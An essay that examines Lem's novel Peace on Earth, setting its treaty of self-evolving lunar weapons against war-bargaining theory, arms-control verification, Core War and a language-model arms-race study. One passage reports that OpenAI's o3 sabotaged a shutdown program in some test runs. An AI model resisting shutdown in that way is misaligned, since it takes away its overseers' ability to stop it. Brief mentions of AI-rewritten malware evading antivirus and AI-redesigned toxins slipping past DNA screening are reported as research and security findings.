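Each country programs its own "planet machines" on Earth, which are something between a factory and a robot. People had used them for a couple of years to explore the solar system. They can change and multiply by themselves, so nobody has to go with them to invent the next weapon. Tichy thinks the same treaty would have been senseless in the twentieth century, when innovation still depended on people.

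The Lunar Agency, which the UN set up, flies the machines to the Moon and sets them down in national sectors. These run from pole to pole like the segments of an orange, and the superpowers have the larger ones. A principle of parity limits how much of each kind of equipment a country may send, and international commissions supervise the move. Scientists and generals check that their own country's devices work after unloading, and then they must all fly home together. After that, nobody may go to the Moon, not even the Agency.

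The Agency and the commissions have written locks into the machines' programs so that one sector cannot attack another. Sensors raise the alarm if anything, "even a metal ant", crosses into the no man's land between sectors. Two rings of guards surround the Moon, and neither depends on Earth. A government that wants to fight must ask the Agency for permission to use its sector. It cannot ask secretly, so the country it threatens will ask too, and the weapons of both will start to return to Earth.

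Because countries need permission to bring their weapons back, they would race to retrieve them instead of attacking by surprise. Thomas Schelling, an American economist and strategist, described such a race in a 1962 essay on total disarmament. He argued that disarmed countries can still threaten each other with rearming, so peace depends on whether a small head start would decide the war. The crew of Apollo 11 took two and a half days to fly home. If the weapons take as long to return, a country that applies a day before its victim will have them a day earlier, and on a planet without other weapons a day might be enough to win. The Agency could prevent this by releasing both arsenals at the same time, but Tichy's summary of the treaty includes no such rule.

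### Four impossibilities

The director of the Lunar Agency tells Tichy that the treaty has made four impossible things possible:

1. The arms race continues while the whole world disarms.
2. Countries arm at maximum speed and at no cost.
3. Each country is safe from surprise attack but keeps the right to wage war.
4. Armies no longer exist, and yet they do, because the general staffs stay on and can think up anything they like.

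The right to wage war means little, because a country loses it if the Agency may refuse permission, and if the Agency may not refuse, permission is only a public announcement. The general staffs can plan any campaign they like, but they don't know what weapons they would have.

Professor Lax-Gugliborc, who works on communications and remotes at the Agency's base, later adds a fifth impossibility. Governments both want and don't want to learn the truth about the Moon, and each wants a different truth.

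### The doctrine of ignorance

What keeps the peace, according to Tichy, is the "doctrine of ignorance". It amounts to this argument:

1. Each government knows that its lunar weapons are improving, but it cannot observe them.
2. Nobody can predict the course of evolution, so nobody can calculate what the weapons have become.
3. No government can therefore know whether its arsenal is stronger than its rivals'.
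4. A government that doesn't know this cannot count on victory.
5. A government that cannot count on victory will not risk a war.

Tichy asks whether a country could keep an exact copy of its lunar computers on Earth and watch what the copy does. The director replies that the Agency tried this with identical computers and programs, and the results diverged. He compares it to predicting a chess tournament between a hundred computers in Moscow by letting a hundred identical ones play in New York. But identical computers with identical programs and data play identical games, so the divergence must come from chance or from differences in what the machines encounter. Even then, a government could run a thousand copies to learn how strong its arsenal was likely to be on average. It could do the same for a rival only if it stole the rival's program, so governments would have a strong reason to steal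 these programs.

The conclusion has serious support from history. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied about three centuries of wars and found that leaders are usually optimistic when they start one. A review by the Hoover Institution quotes his rule that war is unlikely if neither side is confident of victory, or if both expect to win only after long fighting, but highly likely if both expect an easy win. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 edition, Lehmann gives Vladimir Putin's expectation of a quick success in Ukraine as a classic example.

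Blainey's findings fit less well with the principle of parity. Kirkus Reviews (1973) reported that he rejected the balance of power as the best guarantee of peace and found that clear superiority on one side was more likely to prevent war. He regarded war as a dispute about measurement, and two sides of nearly equal strength can easily disagree about who would win. Lem's treaty starts the rivals with balanced forces and then bans measuring. Blainey's publisher, Simon & Schuster, adds that in some wars one side expected only to avoid defeat, and a government that has never seen its lunar weapons could easily hope to do the same.

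### Two states and a hundred dollars

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a failure of bargaining. Two states have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives the winner everything. If both put their chances at 50 per cent, war is worth

0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30

dollars to each. Both would be better off with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30, so they can bargain over everything between $30 and $70. But if each is certain of winning, war seems to be worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can give both of them that.

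The same arithmetic covers the cases in between. If one state puts its own chance of winning at *p* and the other puts its own at *r*, a split that satisfies both exists as long as

(100p − 20) + (100r − 20) ≤ 100, or p + r ≤ 1.4.

Accurate estimates of each side's chance of winning would add up to 1. Because war is costly, the two sides can overrate themselves by a total of 0.4 before a peaceful split becomes impossible.

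| First state's estimate of its chances | Second state's estimate of its chances | Least each will accept | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | $10 and $10 | yes, easily |
| 50% | 50% | $30 and $30 | yes |
| 65% | 65% | $45 and $45 | yes, just |
| 50% | 95% | $30 and $75 | no |
| 80% | 80% | $60 and $60 | no |

The row with 50 and 95 per cent resembles the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, one of Fearon's cases, though the costs here are invented. The Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if his forces attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Russia, thinking Japan wouldn't dare to attack, refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria, so Japan attacked despite the odds. The last step of Lem's argument is therefore false as it stands, because a government that isn't confident of winning may still prefer war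 to a bad peace. At even odds, a state that has only $10 of the $100 gains by fighting unless its rival raises its share to at least $30.

Still, the doctrine does better in Fearon's theory than this suggests. Fearon argues that two rational governments can both expect to win because each knows something the other doesn't, such as its war plans or the quality of its troops. With the same information, they should reach the same estimate. They could share what they know, but each has reason to bluff or to hide its weaknesses. On Lem's Moon neither government has information about the finished weapons, so neither can hide any. If they began with equal forces, both should put their chances at about 50 per cent, and a bluff about secret lunar weapons would convince nobody, because the bluffer couldn't know about them either.

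The treaty would work well for the rational leaders Fearon describes, but governments may be less rational, and then it would work rather badly. Blainey blamed overconfidence on moods with no basis in fact, which can arise even when a government has no information. Each country wrote the first programs for its own machines, so a government that is proud of its engineers might put its chances at 80 per cent. If its rival is equally proud, they are in the last row of the table. On Earth, spy satellites and foreign manoeuvres might make them reconsider, but under the doctrine of ignorance no evidence can reach them.

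Ignorance about weapons also leaves other causes of war in place. Fearon points out that states can agree about their relative strength and still fight if one of them misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. War also becomes more likely as its cost falls. If it drops from $20 to $2 for each side, peace holds only while *p* and *r* add up to no more than 1.04, so slight overconfidence is enough to start a war. Armies without soldiers lower the cost because a government loses fewer of its own people. In Lem's scheme, the weapons have to return to Earth before anybody can use them against a rival, which keeps war terrible. Without the locks between the sectors, governments might be tempted to settle their disputes on the Moon, where nobody lives.

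Fearon's other main cause of war is the commitment problem, in which states would prefer a bargain to fighting but cannot trust each other to keep it. Tichy describes a danger of this kind. Whoever first learned the state of the lunar weapons would gain "immediate supremacy on Earth", so a country that expected a rival to find out would have reason to act beforehand. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* similarly argues that both of Fearon's causes, and especially the lack of reliable commitments, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

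The Lunar Agency takes the danger seriously. When it decides to send Tichy to the Moon, he works out that the safest way to keep his report secret would be to kill him as soon as he delivers it. He tells his colleagues this just before a launch attempt, and they freeze. One of them, a mathematician, explains that the computer's solution left out any "coefficient of ethics".

### Inspection that reveals too much

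Most arms treaties need a way to catch cheats, and inspection is the obvious one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse it. In their model one state promises not to build a weapon and receives a reward from its rival for keeping the promise. The cheat loses the reward if spies notice his attempt, or if he succeeds and everyone sees the weapon. Leaving out the discount for the future, the promise holds without inspections if

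(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, τ is the chance that spies detect an attempt that hasn't succeeded, and *S* is the most the rival can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. If λ is 10 per cent, *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, the right side is 5. The chance of losing the reward must then be at least 25 per cent, so τ must be at least one in six. If τ is lower than that, the rival needs inspectors.

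But inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. A visit to confirm that a base has no forbidden missiles may also show how to attack it. If the rival learns enough, it may do better by breaking the agreement and using what it knows. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. When it is severe, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side is too dangerous for the other, and no treaty is possible.

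They find this pattern in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming in the past two centuries:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The suspicion was reasonable. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.
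- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count.
- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. Their 1972 agreement, for example, counted missile launchers, which satellites could photograph.

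A more recent case is New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases after helping Ukraine to attack them. The treaty expired in February 2026.

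Lem's Lunar Agency faces the same trade-off. When frightened politicians demand regular inspections of the sectors, its spokesmen reply that nobody could rule out espionage. The treaty had avoided this problem by having commissions inspect the machines before and during the move, when the information is about to go out of date. After that there is nothing on the Moon to verify, because every weapon is legal there. Publishers Weekly's name for the arrangement, "a kind of super-detente", is therefore slightly misleading. In the détente of the 1970s the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, whereas Lem's treaty depends on nobody observing the weapons on the Moon.

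Verification is much harder on Earth, where everybody has promised to keep no weapons and inspectors would have to confirm it. Lem never mentions in the essay how hard it is to count tiny weapons, but in the novel Lax-Gugliborc says that one can count missiles and satellites "but not artificial bacteria". Such weapons would push τ close to zero, and by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning a country would then keep some hidden at home. The Geneva Agreement solves the verification problem on the Moon, where it hardly mattered, but not on Earth.

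### Guarding the guards

The experts who designed the treaty knew that each country would try to smuggle in machines to blind the guards or to send false data to Earth in the guards' name. A second system could check the first, but somebody could corrupt the second too, and then a third would be needed. Tichy calls this problem a *regressus ad infinitum*, an endless regress, and says the experts solved it "quite simply" with two rings. The inner ring guards the sectors, the outer ring guards the inner one, and both are independent of Earth.

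Two rings of guards still leave the outer one unguarded. The experts rely on the fact that no government can give the guards orders once they are installed. That prevents later interference, but an engineer could still hide something in them before they leave Earth. In 1984, the year Lem finished the novel, the American programmer Ken Thompson published a lecture that shows how well such a trick can work. He described a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, which secretly added a back door to a login program. Whenever it translated a new version of itself, it also added the code that inserted the back door. Someone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not write entirely yourself, and every country that relies on the lunar guards has to trust such code.

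Two rings would still help if rival teams built them separately, because a saboteur would then have to corrupt both. But one agency is responsible for the whole scheme, and Lax-Gugliborc warns Tichy that it "can't hire angels" and that its staff represent different interests. One of his own assistants has already leaked his latest invention. Guarding the system therefore still depends on people, whom the designers wanted to leave out.

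Independence also means that nobody can correct the guards. They are to remain unchanged for a hundred years while the weapons inside go on evolving, which seems to favour the weapons. The Agency eventually complains that the system has worked too well, since it can confirm only that nothing has crossed the borders between sectors. Tichy does not explain how guards that take no orders from Earth would let the weapons out if a government received permission to use them.

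### The law that already applies to the Moon

A real treaty, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, restricted weapons on the Moon long before Lem wrote the novel. It has more than 110 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or on the Moon. It also reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and the testing of "any type of weapons" there. Soldiers may go to the Moon, but only for peaceful work such as research. Other articles bar countries from claiming territory there and allow them to visit each other's lunar stations with reasonable notice.

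| | Outer Space Treaty | Geneva Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on the Moon | none | all of them |
| Weapons on Earth | no limits | none |
| Lunar territory | no country may claim any | national sectors |
| Access to the Moon | free, with visits to each other's stations | nobody |
| Supervision | by the member states | by automatic guards |

Lem's treaty reverses the real one, so his governments would have to withdraw from the real one first, which takes a year's notice. In 1959, before the real treaty was negotiated, the US Army had drawn up Project Horizon, a plan for a lunar outpost with twelve soldiers. But a base on the Moon offered few advantages over a submarine and cost far more, so the superpowers gave up little by agreeing to ban lunar bases. They could also verify the ban fairly well without inspectors, because nobody can launch a Moon rocket unnoticed.

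The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is harder to check, since observers on the ground can't tell a warhead inside a satellite from any other cargo. In February 2024 the United States said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space, but that April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

### Why Tichy finds the scheme absurd

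Tichy calls the arrangement "quite absurd". He argues that an arsenal nobody knows about is useless in politics, so governments should have disarmed and left the Moon out of it. His first point is also the joke in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter an attack and forgets to tell anyone. Lem's governments at least all know that the lunar arsenals exist, but they can't threaten anyone with a particular weapon or know whether a threat is empty.

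The scheme has a better defence than Tichy allows. In a completely disarmed world, a country that had hidden a few dozen bombs could dictate terms to everybody else. The lunar weapons would give the other countries a way to respond, and fear of them might deter cheating. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American journalist Jonathan Schell made a related proposal, which he called weaponless deterrence. He wanted the nuclear powers to destroy their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks, so that a cheat would soon face rearmed opponents. Unlike Schell's governments, which would know what they could rebuild, Lem's would be recalling weapons they had never seen, with no assurance that the weapons would obey them or even work in the Earth's gravity.

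The scheme also lets every nation feel powerful because of its arsenal on the Moon, and that feeling seems to be why the generals and politicians accept disarmament at home. Tichy admits that talk of simple disarmament had never produced results.

### What the delay is worth

Tichy says the weapons on the Moon don't cost a cent, because the sun supplies the energy and the Moon the raw materials. The possible saving is large, since Coe and Vaynman put global military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 per cent of world output.

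Getting the machines there is another matter. The American company Astrobotic has advertised delivery to the lunar surface at $1.2 million per kilogram. At that price a whole year of the world's military spending would carry

2.7 × 10¹² / 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.25 million kilograms,

or 2,250 tonnes, the weight of about thirty-five heavy tanks. Bigger rockets should bring the price down a great deal, but the sum shows why the machines have to multiply after they land. The saving on Earth is also only as good as the promise to disarm. If governments suspect each other of keeping weapons they cannot count, they will go on paying for an arms race at home as well.

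The treaty also gives governments more time before a war, and the value of that time depends on how the weapons change. If the treaty reduced the risk of a major war from 1 per cent a year to 0.2 per cent, the chance of a century without one would rise from 37 to 82 per cent. But if the weapons that eventually returned were more than five times as destructive as those the governments sent away, the expected damage per year would be greater than before. The doctrine of ignorance prevents anyone from checking how destructive the weapons have become. Governments never have to settle which of them is stronger, but each year they know less about how much damage a war would do.

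Lax-Gugliborc thinks the plan was doomed from the start, because destruction has only "moved in space and time" and that cannot last forever. He suspects some governments are spreading fear of a lunar invasion so they can break the doctrine of ignorance and return to ordinary power politics. He still wants to prolong the treaty. Any news Tichy brings back could upset the peace, so Lax-Gugliborc offers to pretend for about a year that his latest remote isn't ready, which would probably make the mission fail. Tichy says he believes him and asks for the remote anyway.

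## Weapons that design their successors

The Lunar Agency doesn't know what the weapons on the Moon have become, but it knows how they develop, because it delivered the machines and dug the foundations. Before the mission, its director explains to Tichy that each national sector contains two computers, which he calls simulators, with factories around them. One simulator designs weapons and the other designs ways to defeat them. The director compares the pair to a computer that plays chess with itself, except that the moves, the pieces and the board can all change.

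### From simulation to battle

Tichy is relieved at first, since a simulated weapon seems as harmless as a sheet of paper. But the simulation is only the first stage:

1. The first simulator invents a weapon, or rather a whole system of warfare, much as nature might produce a new predator.
2. The second simulator finds a weakness in it and designs something to exploit the weakness.
3. The first simulator improves its design and the second answers again. In principle this could go on for a million years.
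4. After a time that each country's programmers chose before launch, the factories build the designs that have survived.
5. Some of the new weapons may go into storage. The others fight each other inside the sector, and they really destroy each other.

In her Robohub review, Robin Murphy describes the lunar machines as robots that improve through simulation and machine learning. That is a fair summary in current terms, but Lem's method is closer to breeding, in which a program produces variants and discards the losers.

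Lem doesn't say whether the results of the real battles go back to the simulators. They should, because designs that evolve in one setting often depend on its peculiarities. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell two tones apart. A few of its cells had no visible connection to the others, but the circuit got worse when he disabled them, and the design worked less well on another part of the same chip. The generals in the novel worry that weapons adapted to the Moon won't work on Earth, and Thompson's circuit suggests they are right.

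Manufacturing would limit the process more than computing would. Tichy recalls that the Moon has no lodes of metal, which should limit what the machines can build. Lunar soil contains iron, aluminium and titanium, but they are bound to oxygen, and separating them takes a lot of energy.

### The coefficient of risk

A country that runs its simulators for longer gets better weapons, but it has none until production starts. Each government therefore had to decide how long to wait, a choice the director calls the coefficient of risk.

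Suppose that two countries start their simulators on the same day, and that a crisis is equally likely in each of the next ten years. Weapons improve with every year of simulation but stay the same once built. The country that builds first is ahead until its rival builds. The rival then has better weapons because it waited longer, so it is ahead for the rest of the ten years.

| Waiting times | Years in which the quicker country is ahead | Years in which the slower country is ahead |
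|---|---|---|
| 1 year against 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 years against 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 year against 7 | 6 | 3 |

Waiting five years beats waiting one, and waiting seven beats waiting five, but waiting one year beats waiting seven. In general, a country that waits *l* years does better than a rival that waits a shorter time *s* if

10 − l > l − s, or 2l < 10 + s.

No waiting time is best against every rival. A government that knew its rival's waiting time could always find a better one in response, and its spies would need to learn only that number.

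The director makes the dilemma look harder than it is. A country could build modest weapons early and keep its simulators running, just as air forces buy a fighter and then order improved versions for decades. Only a shortage of metal or factory space would prevent this, and the Moon may have too little metal if Tichy remembers correctly.

### Whether there is an ultimate weapon

The director sees two possible outcomes. In one, the arms race produces an ultimate weapon that nothing can defeat, including itself, so the arsenals fill with it and nothing more happens. The Agency would like this outcome, but the director doesn't expect it, because natural evolution has never produced a species without a weakness.

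The fossil record offers some support. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen found that within a group of related organisms, an old family was about as likely to die out as a young one. He suggested that millions of years of adaptation had not made the old families safer because their competitors, predators and parasites had been adapting too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

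An ultimate weapon can also be impossible for a purely logical reason, as the computer game Core War shows. The Canadian computer scientist A. K. Dewdney presented the game in *Scientific American* in May 1984. Two programs, or "warriors", share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells, and a simulated computer carries out one instruction from each program in turn. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code and its own, and it loses when it tries to execute a cell containing a "bomb". One of Dewdney's first warriors, Dwarf, was four lines long and bombed every fifth cell. Since 8,000 is a multiple of five, Dwarf could keep bombing the memory for ever without hitting itself.

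A spy in *Peace on Earth* mentions Core Wars and Dwarf by name. Lem's text bears the same date as Dewdney's column, so he probably added the names before the book came out. That fits his remark that he thought of the idea behind his ending before he came across it in the magazine.

Core War players soon noticed that three common strategies worked like rock, paper, scissors. A replicator makes copies of itself faster than a bomber can hit them, so it usually beats the bomber. A scanner searches memory for enemy code, finds the copies easily and disables them, so it usually beats the replicator. But scanners tend to be large and slow, so a small bomber often hits them first.

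Suppose the first lunar simulator designs a bomber. The second counters with a replicator, the first with a scanner, and the second with a bomber. After three improvements the simulators have returned to the original design, although each weapon defeated the one before it. A simulator that tests a new weapon only against the latest enemy weapon would record steady progress.

An ultimate arsenal is still possible. If each of the three weapons always beats one of the others and always loses to the other, an army with equal numbers of all three wins a third of its fights against any single type, loses a third and draws a third, so no opponent can exploit it. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every game of this general kind has such a safe mixture. The arms race could therefore stop without an ultimate weapon, but only until somebody invented a fourth type.

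### An arms race with a language model

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, ran something close to Lem's two simulators in Core War. The language model GPT-4.1 mini writes and modifies the warriors. In each round, the system has the model change an existing warrior, tests the new version in battle, sorts the results by behaviour and keeps the best of each kind. The winner of the round joins a list of past champions, and the next round has to produce a warrior that can beat them.

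The researchers counted every set of three champions in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. When each new warrior had to beat ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, there were 77 per cent fewer of these cycles. One evolved warrior also combined copying with bombing, and such hybrids are another way to break the cycle. Lem's director doesn't say whether his simulators keep old weapons to test new ones against. If they don't, much of the evolution on the Moon may have repeated such cycles without overall progress.

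The idea of setting a designer against a tester is older. In 1990 the American computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put sixteen numbers in order. His best network at first needed 65 comparisons. When he also evolved the lists of numbers used to test the networks, favoring lists that the networks failed to sort, the best network needed 61, one more than the human record at the time. The evolving tests kept the search from getting stuck on networks that sorted only easy cases.

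A lunar arsenal has a similar problem, because it trains only against itself and would have to fight weapons from another sector. Kumar and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing their warriors against programs that people had written:

| Warriors | Human-written opponents that they beat |
|---|---|
| One warrior straight from the language model, on average | 1.7% |
| The best of eight attempts for each opponent, all together | 22.1% |
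| One specially evolved warrior for each opponent, all together | 89.1% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a single specialist beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent of the opponents on average. Each had evolved to exploit one enemy. Warriors from the contest with past champions became more general round by round, although they never trained against the human programs. One of the best beat about 80 per cent of those programs.

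So a sector that kept testing its new weapons against its old ones might do fairly well against unfamiliar opponents. But every warrior in Core War follows the same rules and runs in the same memory, whereas two lunar sectors could develop entirely different ways of fighting. The director adds that each sector surely watches the others and reacts to them. That would make the training broader, though it is hard to reconcile with Tichy's recollection that the sectors cannot exchange information.

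Two other results fit Lem's ideas well. Warriors that split into many parallel threads did best, since an opponent has to stop every thread, which is the principle of the microarmy. The search also went worse when the researchers made all the warriors compete for a single place instead of keeping the best of each kind. Tichy remembers that the lunar machines can form separate species, which would seem to help them.

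### Whether copies diverge

The director thinks nobody can predict the lunar weapons because the Agency's identical computers produced different results. One likely cause is chance. Programs that imitate evolution usually rely on random changes, so two copies that draw different random numbers will make different changes. Results can also differ when computers share a calculation, because they may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

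Even a tiny difference is enough if it grows. A difference of one part in a billion that doubles with each generation becomes as large as the thing itself after about thirty generations, because 2³⁰ is a little over a billion. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this effect in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation with the number 0.506 instead of 0.506127 and soon got weather that had nothing in common with the original run.

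But different evolutionary paths can still lead to similar results. In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of bacteria from a single ancestor and gave them all the same food. All twelve evolved larger cells and faster growth. After more than 31,000 generations, one population also began to live on citrate, which had been in the flasks from the start but which the others could not use in the presence of oxygen. Someone who had observed only the other eleven would have predicted the twelfth's growth quite well but not its most important new ability.

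*Digital Red Queen* tests Lem's claim with programs. Kumar and colleagues carried out 96 independent runs, each starting with a different human-written warrior. Over the rounds, the warriors from different runs became more alike in how well they did against 317 human programs. But their code, compared using a numerical summary of the text, stayed as different as before.

The convergence in behaviour was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. Complete convergence would take exponentially many rounds on their fitted trend. All the runs used the same language model, which might explain part of the similarity, though the code would then probably have become more similar too.

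The director is therefore probably right that a copy on Earth would not show a government the designs of its lunar weapons. But it might show their overall strength, which matters more to a military commander. A stolen design would also weaken the doctrine of ignorance. A simple statistical model given only a warrior's code explained about 46 per cent of the variation in how many human programs the warrior could beat or draw with. Its predictions were far from certain, but making them required no battles.

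### Germs and weapons

In the director's view, evolution limits how deadly germs become, because germs that kill all their hosts die with them. Weapons have no such limit, because weapons research aims to crush the enemy and weapons have no instinct of self-preservation.

Biologists explain why germs are not deadlier by counting the new infections each strain causes. A mild strain might infect one new host a week for eight weeks, for a total of eight. A deadly strain might infect three a week but kill its host after two weeks, for a total of six. A middling strain that infected two a week for five weeks would cause ten infections, so it would spread best. Something similar happened after Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to kill rabbits. At first the virus killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years the most common strains killed between 70 and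 95 per cent.

The director states the rule too broadly. A germ spares its host only if it needs the host alive to spread. Anthrax spreads when its victim's carcass releases spores, which can survive in the soil for decades, so killing the host helps it spread. Even the milder rabbit virus killed most of the rabbits.

He is right that an artificial contest has no such limit unless somebody builds one in. In *Digital Red Queen*, for example, a warrior never gains anything by sparing its opponent. A battle between two warriors has two points available, spread evenly over the length of the battle and shared among those still alive. If both survive to the end, each gets one point. If one kills the other halfway through, it gets half a point for the first half and a full point for the second, so it finishes with 1.5 and its victim with 0.5.

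The same rule refutes his other claim. Nobody gave the warriors a wish to survive, but those that stay alive score more points, so the program keeps them and discards the rest. Lunar weapons that fight each other would go through the same selection. They might learn not to attack the factories, because a weapon that wrecks the factory that builds it will have no successors, but nothing in the process would teach them to spare people.

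The weapons wouldn't need a motive to attack people. Tichy recalls the public's fear that the machines may unite against the Earth, and admits that a lifeless army would gain nothing by it. But cancer doesn't benefit anyone either, and it is an inevitable result of how higher organisms evolved.

### Instinct or mind

The scientists in the novel disagree about whether the lunar weapons will become intelligent. Professor Lax-Gugliborc tells Tichy that Sibelius, who never appears in the book, and others like him think evolution on the Moon has gone backwards, from intelligence to instinct. The argument is that an intelligent weapon is not the best weapon, because it can become frightened, get ideas or stop wanting to be a weapon. Lax-Gugliborc believes that the machines have already surpassed human intelligence, because "he who sows evolution reaps mind". He says that a mind serves nobody unless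 it must, and that nothing on the Moon forces it to, but he admits that he does not know what is there. In the English translation, it is hard to tell where he stops reporting Sibelius's view and starts giving his own.

Evolution on Earth favours Sibelius on the first point. Most living things are still microbes after more than three billion years, and human intelligence has appeared once. Simplification is common. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their gut because their hosts digest their food for them. The American biologist Thomas Ray saw the same in Tierra, a computer world he built around 1990 for self-copying programs. He started it with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours'. Shorter programs copied themselves faster, and selection in Tierra favoured only faster copying.

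Competition can also reward cleverness when it helps a side win. In 2019 OpenAI published an experiment in which simulated teams learned hide-and-seek by playing against each other hundreds of millions of times. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the walls using ramps, and the hiders responded by locking up the ramps before the game began. Nobody had told either side to use tools. But the teams learned skills for only one game, which is far from developing a mind that might refuse to play.

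Both scientists may be right about different machines. A weapon needs to be cheap and good at one job, so it will probably stay simple. The simulators have to invent entire systems of warfare, and Tichy mentions that the most advanced computers of his time are more intelligent than people. *Digital Red Queen* also uses a language model to design weapons that are short programs with no intelligence. Even so, the quality of these warriors came mostly from selection. The model alone wrote poor ones, and larger models brought no significant improvement in early trials.

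This also affects Lax-Gugliborc's second claim, that a mind will not serve. He overlooks that the contest forces the weapons to obey, in a sense, because a design that doesn't fight loses to one that does. The contest doesn't select the simulators this way. They stay in place whatever they design, so if a mind with its own ideas did develop on the Moon, they would be the place to look for it.

Intelligence need not bring a wish for freedom, but recent models have sometimes disobeyed. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, it sabotaged the shutdown program. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded the model more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. If so, o3 disobeyed because of how its makers had scored it, not because it wished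 to rebel. Its behaviour would then be closer to the lunar contest than to Lax-Gugliborc's free mind.

The dispute affects politics in the novel. A movement of "lunarians" wants to negotiate with the Moon. The director calls them muddled because they imagine a giant computer that has taken over all the sectors and can sign agreements. If Lax-Gugliborc were right, their position would have some merit, but by the end even he says that the contest did not produce intelligence.

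### Where people still choose

No army is known to have anything like Lem's complete lunar system, in which software designs weapons, tests them and orders their production. Parts of such a system exist, but in each of them people still make decisions that Lem's governments made only once, before launch.

Fighter tactics come closest to the two simulators. In 2020 a program from the small American company Heron Systems, trained by fighting a league of other programs, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In May and June 2025, the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI system called Centaur fly a real Gripen fighter, in one test against another Gripen. Centaur, which had practised in simulation, manoeuvred by itself but only signalled to the pilot when to fire.

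Ukraine has built a kind of selection into its drone supply. Units earn points for hits they can prove on video, and since 2025 they have been able to spend those points on an online market run by Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency. Models that work well get more orders, and other manufacturers have to improve their drones or lose customers. This resembles the battles inside a lunar sector, except that soldiers choose the winners and engineers design the successors. Soldiers also know things that the score leaves out, such as whether a drone is likely to explode while they are handling it.

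Software weapons can change without a factory, so they could evolve much faster. In November 2025 Google described PromptFlux, experimental malware that requested new versions of its own code from the company's Gemini model to evade antivirus programs. It was still in development and could not yet break into a network. The rewriting served only to disguise it, and PromptFlux could not evolve because it had no way to test whether a new version was better than the old one.

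In biology, people have deliberately taken the roles of both simulators. Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in October 2025 that they had used AI tools to redesign 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. They then tested the variants against the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and many got through. The researchers helped write a patch, after which the software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. They restricted access to the most sensitive data and never made the proteins, whereas Lem's machines would have gone on to step 4.

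In all these cases people also decide what counts as success. Kumar and colleagues wrote the scoring rule and chose which kinds of behaviour to treat as distinct. A small mistake in such a rule matters more the longer a contest runs without supervision, and Lem's governments cannot correct the rules they set.

Real armies can test a weapon again after it changes, if they take the time. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a system that changes through machine learning to be tested again. This brings back the coefficient of risk in another form, because soldiers have to fight with the old software while testers examine the new. An army that tests for less time gets its improvements sooner, but during a war it may take a while to notice flaws that longer testing would have found.

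## What Tichy finds on the Moon and what comes back

In *Peace on Earth*, nobody can test the weapons again or even look at them once they are on the Moon. The Lunar Agency knows only that nothing seems to have crossed the borders between the national sectors.

### The lunar cancer

People begin to fear that weapons in different sectors will communicate and then attack the Earth together. The sectors cannot exchange data, but they might send signals through the rock, as tremors that look like natural moonquakes. Some scientists report that tremors are becoming more frequent, and analysts search the readings for hidden codes. Novels, films and seminars take up the subject, which becomes known as "lunar cancer". Nobody believes the Agency's announcement that the odds of an invasion are one in two hundred million.

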